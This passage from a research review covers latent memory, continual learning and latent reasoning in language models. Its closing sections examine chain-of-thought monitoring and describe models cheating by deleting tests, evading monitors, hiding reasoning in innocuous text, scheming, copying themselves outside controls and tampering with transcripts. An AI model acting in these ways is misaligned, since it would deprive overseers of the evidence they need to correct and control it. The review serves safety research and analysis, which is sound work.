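One key can then replace several. Finally, the software calculates new values so that attention returns nearly the same result as before. On 60,000 tokens of patient records, the fastest version took about 15 seconds on one H200 chip, and a more accurate one took about two and a half minutes.

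*Memorilla* (Fallahpour, Idehpour and colleagues, 2026) stores one vector for each document, conversation or agent turn. A separate frozen model computes each vector once. A small trained network then compares each question with every stored vector and produces 16 new vectors, which the main model receives before the question, where token vectors would normally go. The same store therefore yields a different memory for each question, and adding a document requires no retraining.

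Other designs of this kind differ in how they use space and computation. *ElasticMem* (2026) gives more vectors to the more informative memories. *FlashMem* (2026) builds its vectors from states that the main model has already computed, which avoids processing the history twice. *NextMem* (2026) trains its vectors so that software can turn them back into the original text, which is useful for facts such as names and dates.

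### Designs that change weights

Google's Titans and its successor, Hope, both keep their memories in weights that change during use. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, the memory module in Titans, M, learns to associate keys with values. For each new piece of input, the model produces a key k and a value v, and M tries to predict v from k. The error then changes M's weights, W:

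W_new = W_old − η × gradient of ‖M(k) − v‖²

Here η is the step size, and the full rule adds momentum and gradual forgetting. Unexpected input causes a large error and therefore a large change, so the memory mostly records surprises. The model reads the memory by running a query through M. In one version, it places the resulting vectors before the next stretch of text.

Hope, which the same researchers introduced in *Nested Learning* (2025), can also change its rules for writing to memory during use, including how strongly to store something and how fast to forget it. It replaces the frozen feed-forward blocks of a transformer with a chain of blocks that update at different speeds. Fast blocks pick up new material, and some of it can gradually reach slower blocks that keep it longer. *Nested Learning* describes catastrophic forgetting as a natural consequence of compressing experience into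 a network of limited size, so such a design can reduce forgetting but probably not eliminate it.

Tandon and colleagues' model stores information from what it reads in its own weights rather than in a separate memory module. Its attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it takes a small training step on the text it has just read, updating feed-forward weights in the top quarter of its layers. Each of those layers also has a second feed-forward block that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned before release.

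This method, called test-time training, depends on preparing the model for its later updates. The original training simulates those updates and adjusts the starting weights so that the model predicts well after them. In a toy experiment, a model without this preparation improved very little by updating itself, while a prepared model did almost as well as one with full attention.

| Design | How it writes | What it stores | How the model reads it |
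|---|---|---|---|
| Cartridges | Trains a cache on synthetic conversations | Vectors | Loads the cache as a prefix |
| Attention matching | Keeps some keys and recalculates the values | Vectors | Loads the smaller cache |
| Memorilla | Encodes each document once | Vectors | Receives 16 vectors made for the question |
| Titans | Updates a memory module on surprising input | Changed weights | Runs a query through the module |
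| Hope | Updates many blocks at different speeds | Changed weights | Runs the changed network |
| Test-time training | Trains on the text it has just read | Changed weights | Runs the changed network |

Only the designs that store vectors are latent memory in the strict sense. An operator can save such a memory as a separate file, load it for one customer and delete it on request. Designs that change weights need a different version of part of the network for each customer, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* notes that operators would then lose the efficiency they usually get from serving many users at once with the same weights.

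Storing vectors may also do less damage to a model's other abilities. Eyuboglu and colleagues compared their trained cache with LoRA, a common method that adds a small set of trainable weights. Enlarging the LoRA version lowered its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test unrelated to the stored text, from 54.7% to 45.3%, while enlarging the cache by a similar amount lowered the score only to 54.3%. This is some of the best evidence for putting new knowledge in vectors.

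### Tests against summaries

Zweiger and colleagues made the most direct comparison between compacting to vectors and compacting to words. They used LongBench v2, a set of questions about long documents, code repositories and tables, and kept the 47 questions that a 4-billion-parameter model answered correctly with the material and incorrectly without it. The material averaged 42,000 tokens. When they ran the model again on these questions, it scored 72.3% with the full material and 17.0% with none.

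| Size after compaction | Attention matching | Written summary |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 59.6% | 23.4% |
| 5% | 66.0% | 29.8% |
| 10% | 70.2% | 44.7% |

At 1%, the ratio in the 200,000-token example, attention matching still scored 61.7%. The pattern was similar on QASPER, which asks for free-form answers about research papers. At 5% of full size, the same family of models scored 0.416 with vectors and 0.219 with a summary, compared with 0.444 with the full papers. On LongHealth, which asks detailed questions about patient records, a summary was no better than no records.

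These differences are large, but the tests put summaries at a disadvantage. The software compacted each text before the model received any questions, and many of the questions concerned small details. An agent in the middle of a job, by contrast, can write its summary to suit its task. The 47 questions were also limited to ones the model needed the document to answer, which magnifies the gap, and at 5% the gap is 31 correct answers against 14. On QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, a summary of about 5% scored 55.2%, compared with 71.1% for the full text. The largest model in the study had 12 billion parameters.

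A memory can also combine words and vectors. When Zweiger and colleagues wrote a summary and then compacted the summary's cache to a fifth of its size, the score stayed about the same, at 55.7%.

Xia, Chen and colleagues (October 2026), in *REMORY*, combined them in the opposite way. Their agent keeps its written summary and adds a limited number of vectors. A small network is trained to produce these vectors so that the model continues much as it would with the full history. On SummHay, which asks a model to report the main insights from many documents and cite a source for each, the vectors hardly changed how many insights the model covered, but they improved its citations. The combined score came close to that of the full context with 5.2% of the input length. The method also improved results on long agent tasks with two recent open models, Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash. This experiment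 is the nearest to how agents work in practice. It suggests that a summary can carry the main points well and still drop useful details, such as where each point came from.

Agents compact their context repeatedly, and each memory affects what they do next. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) observes that researchers have mainly developed general compression methods for a fixed input. An exception is *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026), in which a model compacted its own reasoning while generating it. After every 512 new tokens, the software compressed the oldest 512 uncompressed tokens into 32 vectors. Accuracy was 90.52%, against 92.46% without compression, and the average cache was 3.1 times shorter. The software reused earlier vectors without compressing them again, so errors had little chance to build up.

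Errors build up when a model keeps revising text notes. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested agents that distil their experience into written lessons and keep updating them. Accuracy was 43.2% when the model rewrote its notes in place, 50.0% when it could only add to them, and 76.6% when it kept the full text of the original records and wrote no lessons. Supporters of latent memory can fairly cite this as evidence that written lessons lose a great deal. But the damage came from repeatedly rewriting a compressed memory, and a model that kept recompressing its vectors might lose accuracy in the same way.

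### Tests against full context

If a latent memory holds no more information than the text behind it, a model using it should at best perform as well as it would with the full text in context, unless it can use the vectors better than the text. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that Cartridges, a form of latent memory, roughly matched the full-context score with 38.6 times less memory, averaged over several tests with texts of 100,000 tokens or more.

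They also stored a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with few written sources, for a model with a 128,000-token window. On a translation test, the model scored 11 points higher with the cartridge than with the first 130,000 tokens of the book in its window. The training software had access to parts of the book that didn't fit in the window, so this isn't a case of vectors holding more than text. The cartridge is still an advantage for anyone whose material is too long for the window.

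Fallahpour and colleagues report that Memorilla scored 84.33% on FactKG, which tests whether a claim agrees with a collection of facts, compared with 80.43% when the model saw the whole collection. Across eight tests, Memorilla averaged 49.68, while Mem0, a system that keeps written notes, averaged 38.02.

Training probably explains much of this. Fallahpour and colleagues trained Memorilla's network on practice material from all eight tests, but the model that read the full text got no such training. On a test of adapting to a user's unstated preferences, giving that model the whole conversation history raised its score by at most about three points over giving it none, so it evidently couldn't make good use of the history. In addition, a model with only 4 billion parameters wrote Mem0's notes, and a stronger one might have written better notes.

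Memorilla also did worse than text-based methods where exact details mattered. On PubMedQA, where the source material is only 324 tokens long, it scored 59%, while several methods that passed on text scored 67% to 69%. On questions about stories, it did better than a text search on "why" and "how" but worse on "who" and "which". Fallahpour and colleagues suggest that the vectors keep the general structure of a story but lose exact names.

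The same paper includes a small test of an agent that learns as it goes. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the agent had up to 50 turns to explore rooms, find objects and reach a goal. With Memorilla added to its written history, it won 24.2% of attempts, compared with 18.6% with the written history alone, and it was less likely to wander in circles. The vectors therefore helped the agent use information it already had.

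The success rate with an untrained memory network was 15.3%, lower than with no memory. The benefit therefore came from reinforcement learning in the games, and the agent that relied on text had no equivalent training. The test also measured memory only within a single game of at most 50 turns, so it did not measure lasting improvement over weeks of work.

Designs that change weights show the same trade-off between general understanding and exact recall. The 3-billion-parameter model of Tandon and colleagues predicted text slightly better than a full-attention model at lengths of up to 128,000 tokens, and ran 2.7 times faster at that maximum length. But when they hid a passkey in 128,000 tokens of text, their model retrieved it 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention. This fits their lecture example, in which the listener remembers the intuition but not the words. Such poor recall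 would be a serious weakness for an agent that has to remember a file name or a customer's instruction.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes the experiment that comes closest to continual learning. The researchers behind Hope replaced the feed-forward blocks in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with blocks that update at several speeds, then taught it two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. An ordinary model that learned both in its context window lost the first language when it learned the second. The modified model, with three update speeds, did nearly as well as if it had learned only one. This is good evidence that a model can retain new skills, but the model stored them in its weights, so the result supports weight updates more than stored vectors.

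Some of the most important comparisons appear to be missing. No published test seems to follow, over many separate sessions spanning weeks, both an agent that keeps vectors and an equally well-trained agent that keeps text notes. None of these experiments isolates skills that are hard to put into words, either, for example by giving one agent a latent memory of practice and another the best written instructions a strong model could produce. The results come from models far smaller than those at the leading laboratories. They support the claim about compaction fairly well but leave the claim about hard-to-describe skills mostly untested.

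### Does latent reasoning bring continual learning?

Developers could adopt either latent reasoning or lasting latent memory without the other. Coconut reasons in vectors and might work through a problem in a hundred continuous thoughts, but once it has answered, the software clears the cache, and the next user gets a model with the same weights as before. Conversely, the experiments with Cartridges gave a lasting latent memory to ordinary Llama models, which have no recurrence and reason only in words.

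Carrying a latent state forward doesn't guarantee good retention either. Mamba and RWKV are language models that compress everything they have read into a latent state of fixed size, which they update with each token. In *In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models several tasks in sequence and found that Mamba and RWKV forgot in a more human-like pattern than transformers, but retained less. In Tandon and colleagues' passkey test, a version of Mamba found the key 7% of the time at the greatest length.

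Products released in 2026 also keep latent reasoning separate from continual learning. The technology newsletter Stratechery observes that neither Claude nor GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that reportedly reuses its layers, updates its weights over time. It describes the notes that coding agents keep in text files as a crude form of memory that simulates continual learning.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, may be a partial exception. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that Codex originally compacted long conversations by having the model write a summary. OpenAI later replaced the summary with an encrypted item that preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. According to documentation quoted in a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, the user's messages stay word for word, while the encrypted item replaces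 the model's replies, reasoning and tool results. Neither source specifies whether the item contains vectors or text, and the encryption doesn't show which, because Codex also encrypts ordinary reasoning records. The item is also used to continue one conversation, not to carry what the model learned into new ones.

Latent reasoning wouldn't provide continual learning by itself, but it would give developers a stronger reason to build a memory made of vectors. When a model reasons in words, its intermediate conclusions are in the transcript, and a company can save them cheaply as text. If the model reasons in vectors instead, the transcript may contain only the question and the answer, and the intermediate conclusions are lost unless the company saves the vectors or pays to compute them again.

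## The case that text notes or weight updates will serve instead

Some researchers expect long context windows and well-kept written notes to be enough for most work without latent memory. Others think a model can learn something truly new only by changing its weights, in which case stored vectors and written notes would both fall short, because neither changes the weights.

### Fifty days of notes

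The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes how an agent could learn a job through text alone. After each task, the agent writes a few short memories, such as the language a company prefers, and a longer record of what it did and learned. The memories stay in the context window for every later task, and the agent looks up the longer records on disk when it needs them.

The essay estimates how long this could last. Suppose the window holds a million tokens, a task needs 500,000 of them, and each task adds 1,000 tokens of memories. At ten tasks a day, the space lasts for

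(1,000,000 − 500,000) ÷ (10 × 1,000) = 50 days.

An agent that kept more of the detail on disk and added only 1,000 tokens a day could keep running for 500 days. By then its developer would probably have released a better model, which could take over the notes and compress them.

Writing good notes is hard because the agent has to guess what a fresh copy of itself won't already know. Using them well is also hard, and the essay reports that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, kept bringing up stored notes when they were irrelevant. The essay suggests training both skills together by having one copy of the model write notes and another use them on new tasks. The reward would depend on the second copy's results, with a penalty for long notes. About a tenth of the new tasks would be unrelated to the notes, so that the model learns when to ignore them. This is an untested sketch, although CompactionRL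 already trains agents to write better summaries within a single task. The essay also warns that such training might produce dense notes that people struggle to read.

### Tests of agents with text memory

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) also favours improving an agent's memory while leaving the base model unchanged. But it concedes that current agents can't reliably improve over long deployments, and recent tests mostly support this.

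Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave agents series of related problems. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database that stores prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. An agent that remembers such quirks needs fewer queries later. The researchers measured learning as

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without).

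The best result was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window. With a notepad instead, the same model gained 18.2%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ran with four kinds of text memory:

| Memory | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 20.1% | $18 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves notes | 20.2% | $18 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | 8.6% | $63 |
| Notepad | 7.8% | $14 |

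Plain text can therefore support real learning, but turning a full history into notes often loses much of the benefit. This weakens the case for notes, because the full history eventually outgrows the context window. Agents also stuck to early mistakes, even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), agents with frozen weights worked through 120 tasks, each with five assignments for the same professional role. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. Feedback and a second attempt added a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 systems. These scores reflect ordinary ability as well as learning, since an agent may fail because the work is hard, and failing one assignment locks the later ones.

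Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, had five leading agents build machine-learning models, both starting afresh and keeping their session and files from earlier tasks. Most tasks had a 30-minute limit. Agents that kept their earlier work found good solutions sooner, and led by an average of 24.0 points on a 100-point scale a quarter of the way through the time limit. By the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only Sonnet 4.6 had clearly better final results than when it started afresh.

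Qin and colleagues also tested written lessons on their own. They gave some agents cards summarising earlier experiments on similar problems and gave others cards from unrelated work. The relevant cards improved the first solution for three of four agents but did little for final results. In one case, a very specific card kept Sonnet using a weaker type of model. Each series had only three to five tasks, so the experiment gives little indication of how months of notes would affect results.

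Text notes can interfere with one another, much as weight updates can. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that an instruction learned on one family of code repairs could hurt performance on others. In tests with 27 random task orders, a single shared memory did slightly worse than no updates. Storing the same kind of notes separately for each task family did better than either. Separating notes is much easier than separating skills inside a network, provided the agent can tell which family a new task belongs to.

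*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) offers the most useful comparison of text with weight updates. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, 109 tasks in four settings, including a code repository and a database. The model learned only from its own attempts. They scored each task before the model could learn from it, so any improvement came from earlier tasks.

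| What changed between tasks | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Weights, through self-distillation | 27.1% |
| Weights, through reinforcement learning | 37.0% |
| Context, through records of past attempts | 49.4% |
| Context and weights, through reinforcement learning | 51.6% |

In self-distillation, the model learned to imitate a copy of itself that had seen a successful attempt or feedback. Putting records in the context window helped far more than either weight update, but a model with those records also skipped checks it still needed, such as running a database query before submitting an answer. Reinforcement learning restored many of these checks, and the model kept its shortcuts for familiar material.

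### Why Byrnes thinks new fields need new weights

These tests mostly reward an agent for learning where things are and which methods work. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that building new concepts is the more important kind of learning. Twenty years of work can turn a 15-year-old into a leading expert, and Byrnes thinks that giving the 15-year-old a set of notes could not replace those years. He also believes that a group of language models with fixed weights, sealed off for a century, would not invent whole fields the way a group of human scientists would.

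Byrnes illustrates this with linear algebra. Suppose developers train a model on data with every trace of the subject removed, then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. A person would spend weeks making each idea familiar before moving on to the next. The model's weights never change, so it must work out the whole sequence again, within a limited number of layers, each time it produces a token. Byrnes argues that a chain of thought doesn't help, because it only adds text to a context that the model already can't follow.

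The argument also covers learning by imitation. Suppose a transformer is shown a game-playing program improving from random moves to expert play over a million rounds of training. The transformer may learn to copy the moves, but to keep improving past the end of the record, it would have to reproduce the program's learning process in its latent state while its own weights stayed fixed. An ideal learner with unlimited computing power could discover how to do that. Byrnes doubts that a real transformer could, because it would have to imitate millions of weight updates that build on one another.

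Byrnes extends this doubt to recurrent networks. He accepts that a network with a billion numbers in its latent state could in principle treat them as the weights of a second learner and update them at every step. But he expects that training would never find such a solution, and that running it would take many orders of magnitude more computation than running the second learner directly.

The argument is weaker for vectors than for text. Recurrence across positions lets a model return a half-formed concept to its lower layers and build on it, which removes the limit on depth that makes the textbook example persuasive. The argument then rests on the prediction that training won't teach a model to use that ability for open-ended learning. That prediction may be right, but it doesn't follow from the structure of the network.

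### Replies to Byrnes

Critics answer that a model can write explanations suited to itself. Once it has worked out what a matrix does, it can express the idea in a form that its lower layers process easily, so that the cache holds a usable representation of the concept. They argue that when the model predicts the next token, cached vectors can play much the same role as changed weights. Reinforcement learning could reward a model for writing such explanations and for noticing when one has failed. Byrnes replies that no text could explain eigenvectors within one pass to a model that has never encountered the subject.

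*Introducing talkie* reports an experiment similar to Byrnes's thought experiment. Its developers showed examples of Python functions to models trained only on text from before 1931, then gave them 100 tries at writing each new function. In one success, the prompt contained a function that moves every letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model wrote the function that reverses this, essentially by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. The model had learned something useful about a notation invented decades after its training text was written, but adapting an example is much easier than building a field from its basic concepts.

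A cleaner test of the imitation argument would be to train a model on the record of another learner, end the record well before that learner reached its best play, and see whether the model kept improving beyond anything it had seen. Byrnes knows of no convincing published result of this kind. One critic trained a small recurrent network to imitate a standard method for choosing among slot machines over 50 rounds, and the network kept learning up to round 100. This shows that a network can use its latent state to keep applying a simple learning rule for longer than the rounds it was trained on, though the rule involved no new concepts.

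Other critics accept much of the argument but question how much it matters. Models already know a great deal from training, so even automating AI research might require few new concepts. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that a model could learn a new domain less efficiently than a mathematician and still find new insights in it, as language models have recently done. Occasional fine-tuning on a model's own reasoning might teach it the new concepts it does need. Byrnes's argument is therefore strongest for long, isolated work in a new field, and weaker for an agent learning how a particular company operates.

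### Updating weights without losing old skills

Sparse memory finetuning tries to limit forgetting by changing very few weights. It adds layers that contain a large table of trainable rows, and each piece of text uses only a few of them. Each update changes only the rows that the new material uses most heavily. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) compared this method with full finetuning, which changes every weight, and with LoRA adapters. The sparse method learned individual facts better than either and did much less damage to general knowledge and school mathematics. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added such tables to existing models and also found minimal forgetting, while full finetuning badly damaged mathematical reasoning.

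Protecting a model against forgetting may limit how much it learns. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, repeated the method on a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. Its score on a medical exam rose by 2.5 percentage points, and two measures of forgetting stayed within about one point of the original model. LoRA and full finetuning raised the exam score more but clearly shifted both forgetting measures.

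LoRA adapters have the practical advantage that an operator can detach them. Making one usually requires a training run, but Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI published in February 2026, uses a second network to produce an adapter directly from a document.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested text, vectors and weights under one procedure. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, learned to use tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions, improved financial performance by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Only self-distillation, which uses the previous version of the model as teacher, finished at or above the starting level on all three tasks. Cartridges, the trained caches of Eyuboglu and colleagues, showed little improvement.

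This result counts against latent memory as a way to learn new skills, although Cartridges was designed to store documents. It counts less against text notes in general, because GEPA keeps rewriting one set of instructions, while a company can keep separate files for separate jobs. Weight updates also had weaknesses. When facts on Wikipedia changed, self-distillation was slow to replace the old ones. Reinforcement learning adapted best but was sensitive to errors in the reward.

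A model that updates for years might also become worse at learning, a problem called loss of plasticity. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* reports that standard training techniques substantially reduce this loss. Better use of context might also help with forgetting. In a talk at ICML 2026, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan proposed that a model can make more precise weight updates once it has identified its current task from context.

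Periodic retraining is the most established option. Developers already release new models every few months, trained on more recent material. A comment on *Prosaic Continual Learning* recommends publishing documentation online so that the next generation of models will learn it. This is slow and doesn't work for private information. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* predicts that more frequent updates will appear first where many users can share them, as with recent news, or where a large company can afford its own version of a model.

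### Text, vectors and weights compared

| | Text notes | Latent memory | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | No training, but the model must reread them | Seconds to half an hour of processing for a long text, then quick to load | Usually a training run, and separate weights for each customer |
| Capacity | Almost unlimited on disk, but the window limits what is in use | More detail in the same window space | Uses no window space, but can disturb existing skills |
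| Undoing a lesson | Edit or delete the note | Delete the file, though removing one lesson from it is hard | Restore an old version or detach an adapter |
| Copying | Works across different models | Usually works only between copies of one model | Usually works only between copies of one model |
| Legibility | People can read it | People need tools to interpret it | People need tools to interpret it |

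Being able to copy memory between models matters a lot to a company that changes models every few months. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that two models each benefited from notes the other had accumulated. Vectors and weight changes depend on the network that produced them, so a company would generally have to rebuild them from its original records after switching models. It would have good reason, then, to keep the text even if its agents normally used something else.

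A system can also combine these methods, using notes immediately and training occasionally to move lasting lessons into the weights. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes this as a plausible route to better continual learning and attributes its limited use partly to the cost of frequent updates. Such a system would give up some of the control that text provides, because an employee could still read the original note, but deleting it would not remove a lesson already trained into the weights.

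## The case that latent reasoning raises misalignment risk

Overseers can read a model's chain of thought and an agent's notes because both are text. The main safety argument against latent reasoning is that today's models write out long reasoning only because they have no other way to do it. A model that could reason at length in vectors might plan something harmful and leave no readable sign of it.

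*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) first stated this argument. Its 41 authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. Later work filled in some of the steps.

| Step in the argument | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The most dangerous plans need many steps of reasoning, each building on the last | Theory about planning in general, and a bet about particular harms |
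| In a standard transformer, long chains of such steps must pass through text | Architecture |
| Training on human writing keeps that text mostly readable | Empirical bet |
| Latent recurrence lets long chains bypass text | Architecture, though a model may not learn to use it |
| Overseers then lose evidence of intent during training, testing and use | Empirical bet |
| Misaligned aims are more likely to survive and to affect what a model does | Empirical bet |

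### Reasoning that a model must write down

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's thoughts end up in its chain of thought, which they call the necessity and the propensity to think out loud. Necessity means the model can't finish some tasks without writing. Propensity means it tends to write even on tasks it could finish without doing so.

A coding agent that makes a test pass by deleting it probably needs very little reasoning. Yet models caught cheating like this have often written "Let's hack" first, and monitors have picked it up. A model could lose this tendency to write down its intentions without becoming less capable. Sabotaging a project over several weeks would take more reasoning, because the agent would have to work out who checks its code, what they look for and how to recover if they notice something. If the agent can do that only in writing, it can't hide the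 reasoning without giving up the plan or disguising the text.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to stress tests in which researchers chose tasks that models could do well only with a chain of thought, then looked for prompts that would let them evade a monitor and still succeed. The models struggled to do both.

When a model can do a task without writing out its reasoning, a harmless-looking transcript is only weak evidence of safety. Korbak and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much of the monitors' success so far came from models needing to write their reasoning down, and how much came from models tending to do so even when they didn't need to. If most of it came from that tendency, the architecture has protected overseers less than the argument suggests.

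### How much reasoning harmful plans need

Complexity theory gives some support to the idea that planning takes many sequential steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result about Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of a series of choices with uncertain outcomes. Under widely believed conjectures, a computer can solve these planning problems in a reasonable number of steps, but no circuit can if its depth grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. A network with few layers should therefore struggle to do much planning in one pass. The result is about the hardest problems as they grow without limit, so it doesn't establish how many layers a particular act of sabotage would take.

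Redwood Research, the AI safety group behind the work by Sheffield and colleagues, lists plans that it expects to need long reasoning. A model might set up a copy of itself inside the company but outside its usual controls, or plot to disempower humanity. It could consider many strategies in parallel, but would eventually have to develop one and revise it as problems came up.

Deciding to deceive may take much less thought than carrying out the deception. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses "scheming" for a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later. The essay *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* quotes an illustration from that report, in which a network can perform just under 10,000 serial steps per input and the reasoning behind a decision to scheme takes at least ten. A decision that short could fit inside one forward pass of an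 ordinary transformer, but the longer reasoning about when to act and how to avoid getting caught would not.

Some serious harms need no elaborate plan. An agent with control of a company's payments could send money to the wrong account after almost no thought. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning, and they expect more serious harms to be possible without it as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes work. The argument that latent reasoning raises misalignment risk is therefore strongest for harm that takes patience and concealment.

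### Why people can read the text

The design of a standard transformer guarantees that a long chain of reasoning leaves information in the text, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand that information. Korbak and colleagues also claim that "humans can understand this chain of thought" by default, because the model learns from human writing early in its training.

Later training can weaken that link. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a transformer can in theory hide reasoning in ordinary-looking text so well that no monitor could detect it, and they expect that deliberately training a model to do this would eventually work.

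Developers can also accidentally teach a model to hide its reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* studied training that rewards safe-looking outputs but never scores the reasoning. The model may generalise from writing safe-looking answers to writing safe-looking thoughts. A safe-looking thought also makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer reinforces the thought too.

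Written reasoning is therefore not guaranteed to be honest, but the argument holds as long as text is a better starting point than vectors. A chain of thought starts as human language and training has to push it away from that, while the vectors a network feeds back to itself never had an established meaning for people.

### What latent recurrence changes

Recurrence across positions lets a model carry out long reasoning without putting every step into text. According to Korbak and colleagues, a model with enough latent depth might not need to put any of its thoughts into words. It might still produce text, though, and a full-bandwidth transformer's transcript could look quite normal while part of the reasoning took place in its latent states.

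Such a model might keep the propensity to think out loud, but Redwood Research expects it to lose that propensity more easily than a model that has to write, for two reasons. First, a misaligned model might try to hide incriminating thoughts. Redwood compares this with a 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in which AI agents tampered with their own transcripts. Second, ordinary development selects somewhat against visible signs of misalignment, for example when developers keep adjusting a model until a monitor stops raising alarms.

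In a model that can reason at length only in text, this pressure conflicts with the need to solve hard problems, since removing the thoughts would also remove the ability to solve them. A model with latent recurrence can satisfy both by reasoning without writing it down. This seems to be the most persuasive part of the argument, because it doesn't assume that the model intends to hide anything.

Tests on small models give this argument only partial support. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) found that extra loops made some tasks harder to monitor when the prompt told the model to conceal its reasons, but looped models were not systematically less monitorable than ordinary ones. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) found that the task and the monitor's access to the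 model's internals mattered more than whether the reasoning was written or latent. Both experiments looked at whether a model relied on a hint in the prompt, which takes far less reasoning than planning to evade oversight.

### Harder detection of existing misalignment

Latent reasoning could hide misalignment that a model already has, and it could also make training more likely to produce misalignment. The case for the first risk is stronger, because overseers rely on written reasoning at every stage of a model's development and use.

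During training, the chain of thought can reveal that a model is exploiting a flaw in its reward, such as a test that accepts a fake solution. During testing, it can show that a model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. Korbak and colleagues add that it exposes faulty tests, for instance when an agent fails because of a bug in the software around it. Once the model is in use, a monitor can block an action after reading the reasoning that led to it. If something goes wrong, investigators can look for the model's motive in the transcript.

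*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts about how these sources of evidence might fail. It concludes that current oversight depends on conditions that are likely to erode without effective intervention. In a summary of the report, Taylor calls the chain of thought the most informative monitoring signal available today. Monitoring a model's actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight where harmful acts are obvious, but isn't enough. The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning will become dominant.

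Developers also use written reasoning when they argue that a model is safe to release. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) proposes a safety case in two parts. The developer first shows that the model has no dangerous capabilities when it works without a chain of thought, then shows that a monitor can detect any dangerous capability that depends on one. For a standard transformer, a tester can check the first part by forbidding written reasoning. A latent reasoner under the same restriction could still reason for a thousand steps, so the first part might fail, and good monitoring of the text would not fix that.

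Overseers also cannot assume that good answers come from good reasoning. In one experimental condition in *Ulterior Motives* (2026), models built like Coconut gave moral outputs more than 91% of the time while their latent reasoning followed a distinct, misaligned course.

AI companies accept much of this argument. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), an issue brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, says that standard architectures can't carry out long sequences of reasoning without a chain of thought. It also says that the harm to monitoring is a significant disadvantage of latent reasoning, at least until methods for reading a model's internals offer similar insight.

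### A higher chance that training produces misalignment

The second effect partly follows from the first. When developers see that a model is earning reward by cheating, they can fix the task before training reinforces the habit. If they can't see the cheating, each success makes the model more likely to cheat again. But Korbak and colleagues warn that if developers keep patching whatever a chain-of-thought monitor finds, they may end up selecting for models whose cheating the monitor misses.

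Human language might also directly influence the goals a model develops. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* starts from DeepSeek R1, which can reason at great length, has extensive knowledge of AI training and sometimes cheats on its tasks. Its chains of thought nevertheless showed no scheming in ordinary training.

The essay's explanation is that R1 learned most of what it knows from human text and comparatively little from reinforcement learning. A few megabytes of transcripts are enough to turn the base model into a reasoning model. Human writing very rarely depicts an assistant that works hard on mathematics problems while secretly planning to seize power. Every written token draws on patterns in human writing, which keeps the intermediate steps fairly close to how a person would solve the problem. For the first AI systems that could speed up alignment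 research tenfold, the essay lowers its estimate of the probability of scheming from about 25% to about 15%. Carlsmith's estimate was also about 25%, for goal-directed models capable of scheming and trained with standard methods.

A reply to the essay disputes the evidence with examples from an OpenAI model. The model's reasoning included long attempts to guess how it would be scored in training, and the language became harder to read as training went on. The essay's response is that those examples came from test environments that nudged the model towards breaking rules. If models that reason in text already drift towards gaming their training, human language may provide weaker protection than the essay claims.

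Latent reasoning would weaken that protection further if training could shape the vectors freely. The essay says that concerns about scheming would be high for a human-level mind produced entirely by end-to-end training of something like a recurrent network. Sheffield and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning on text mostly searches among things a model trained on human writing might say. Training that traces errors back through the vectors can instead adjust each one to suit the layer that uses it next, even if the result matches nothing a person could put into words.

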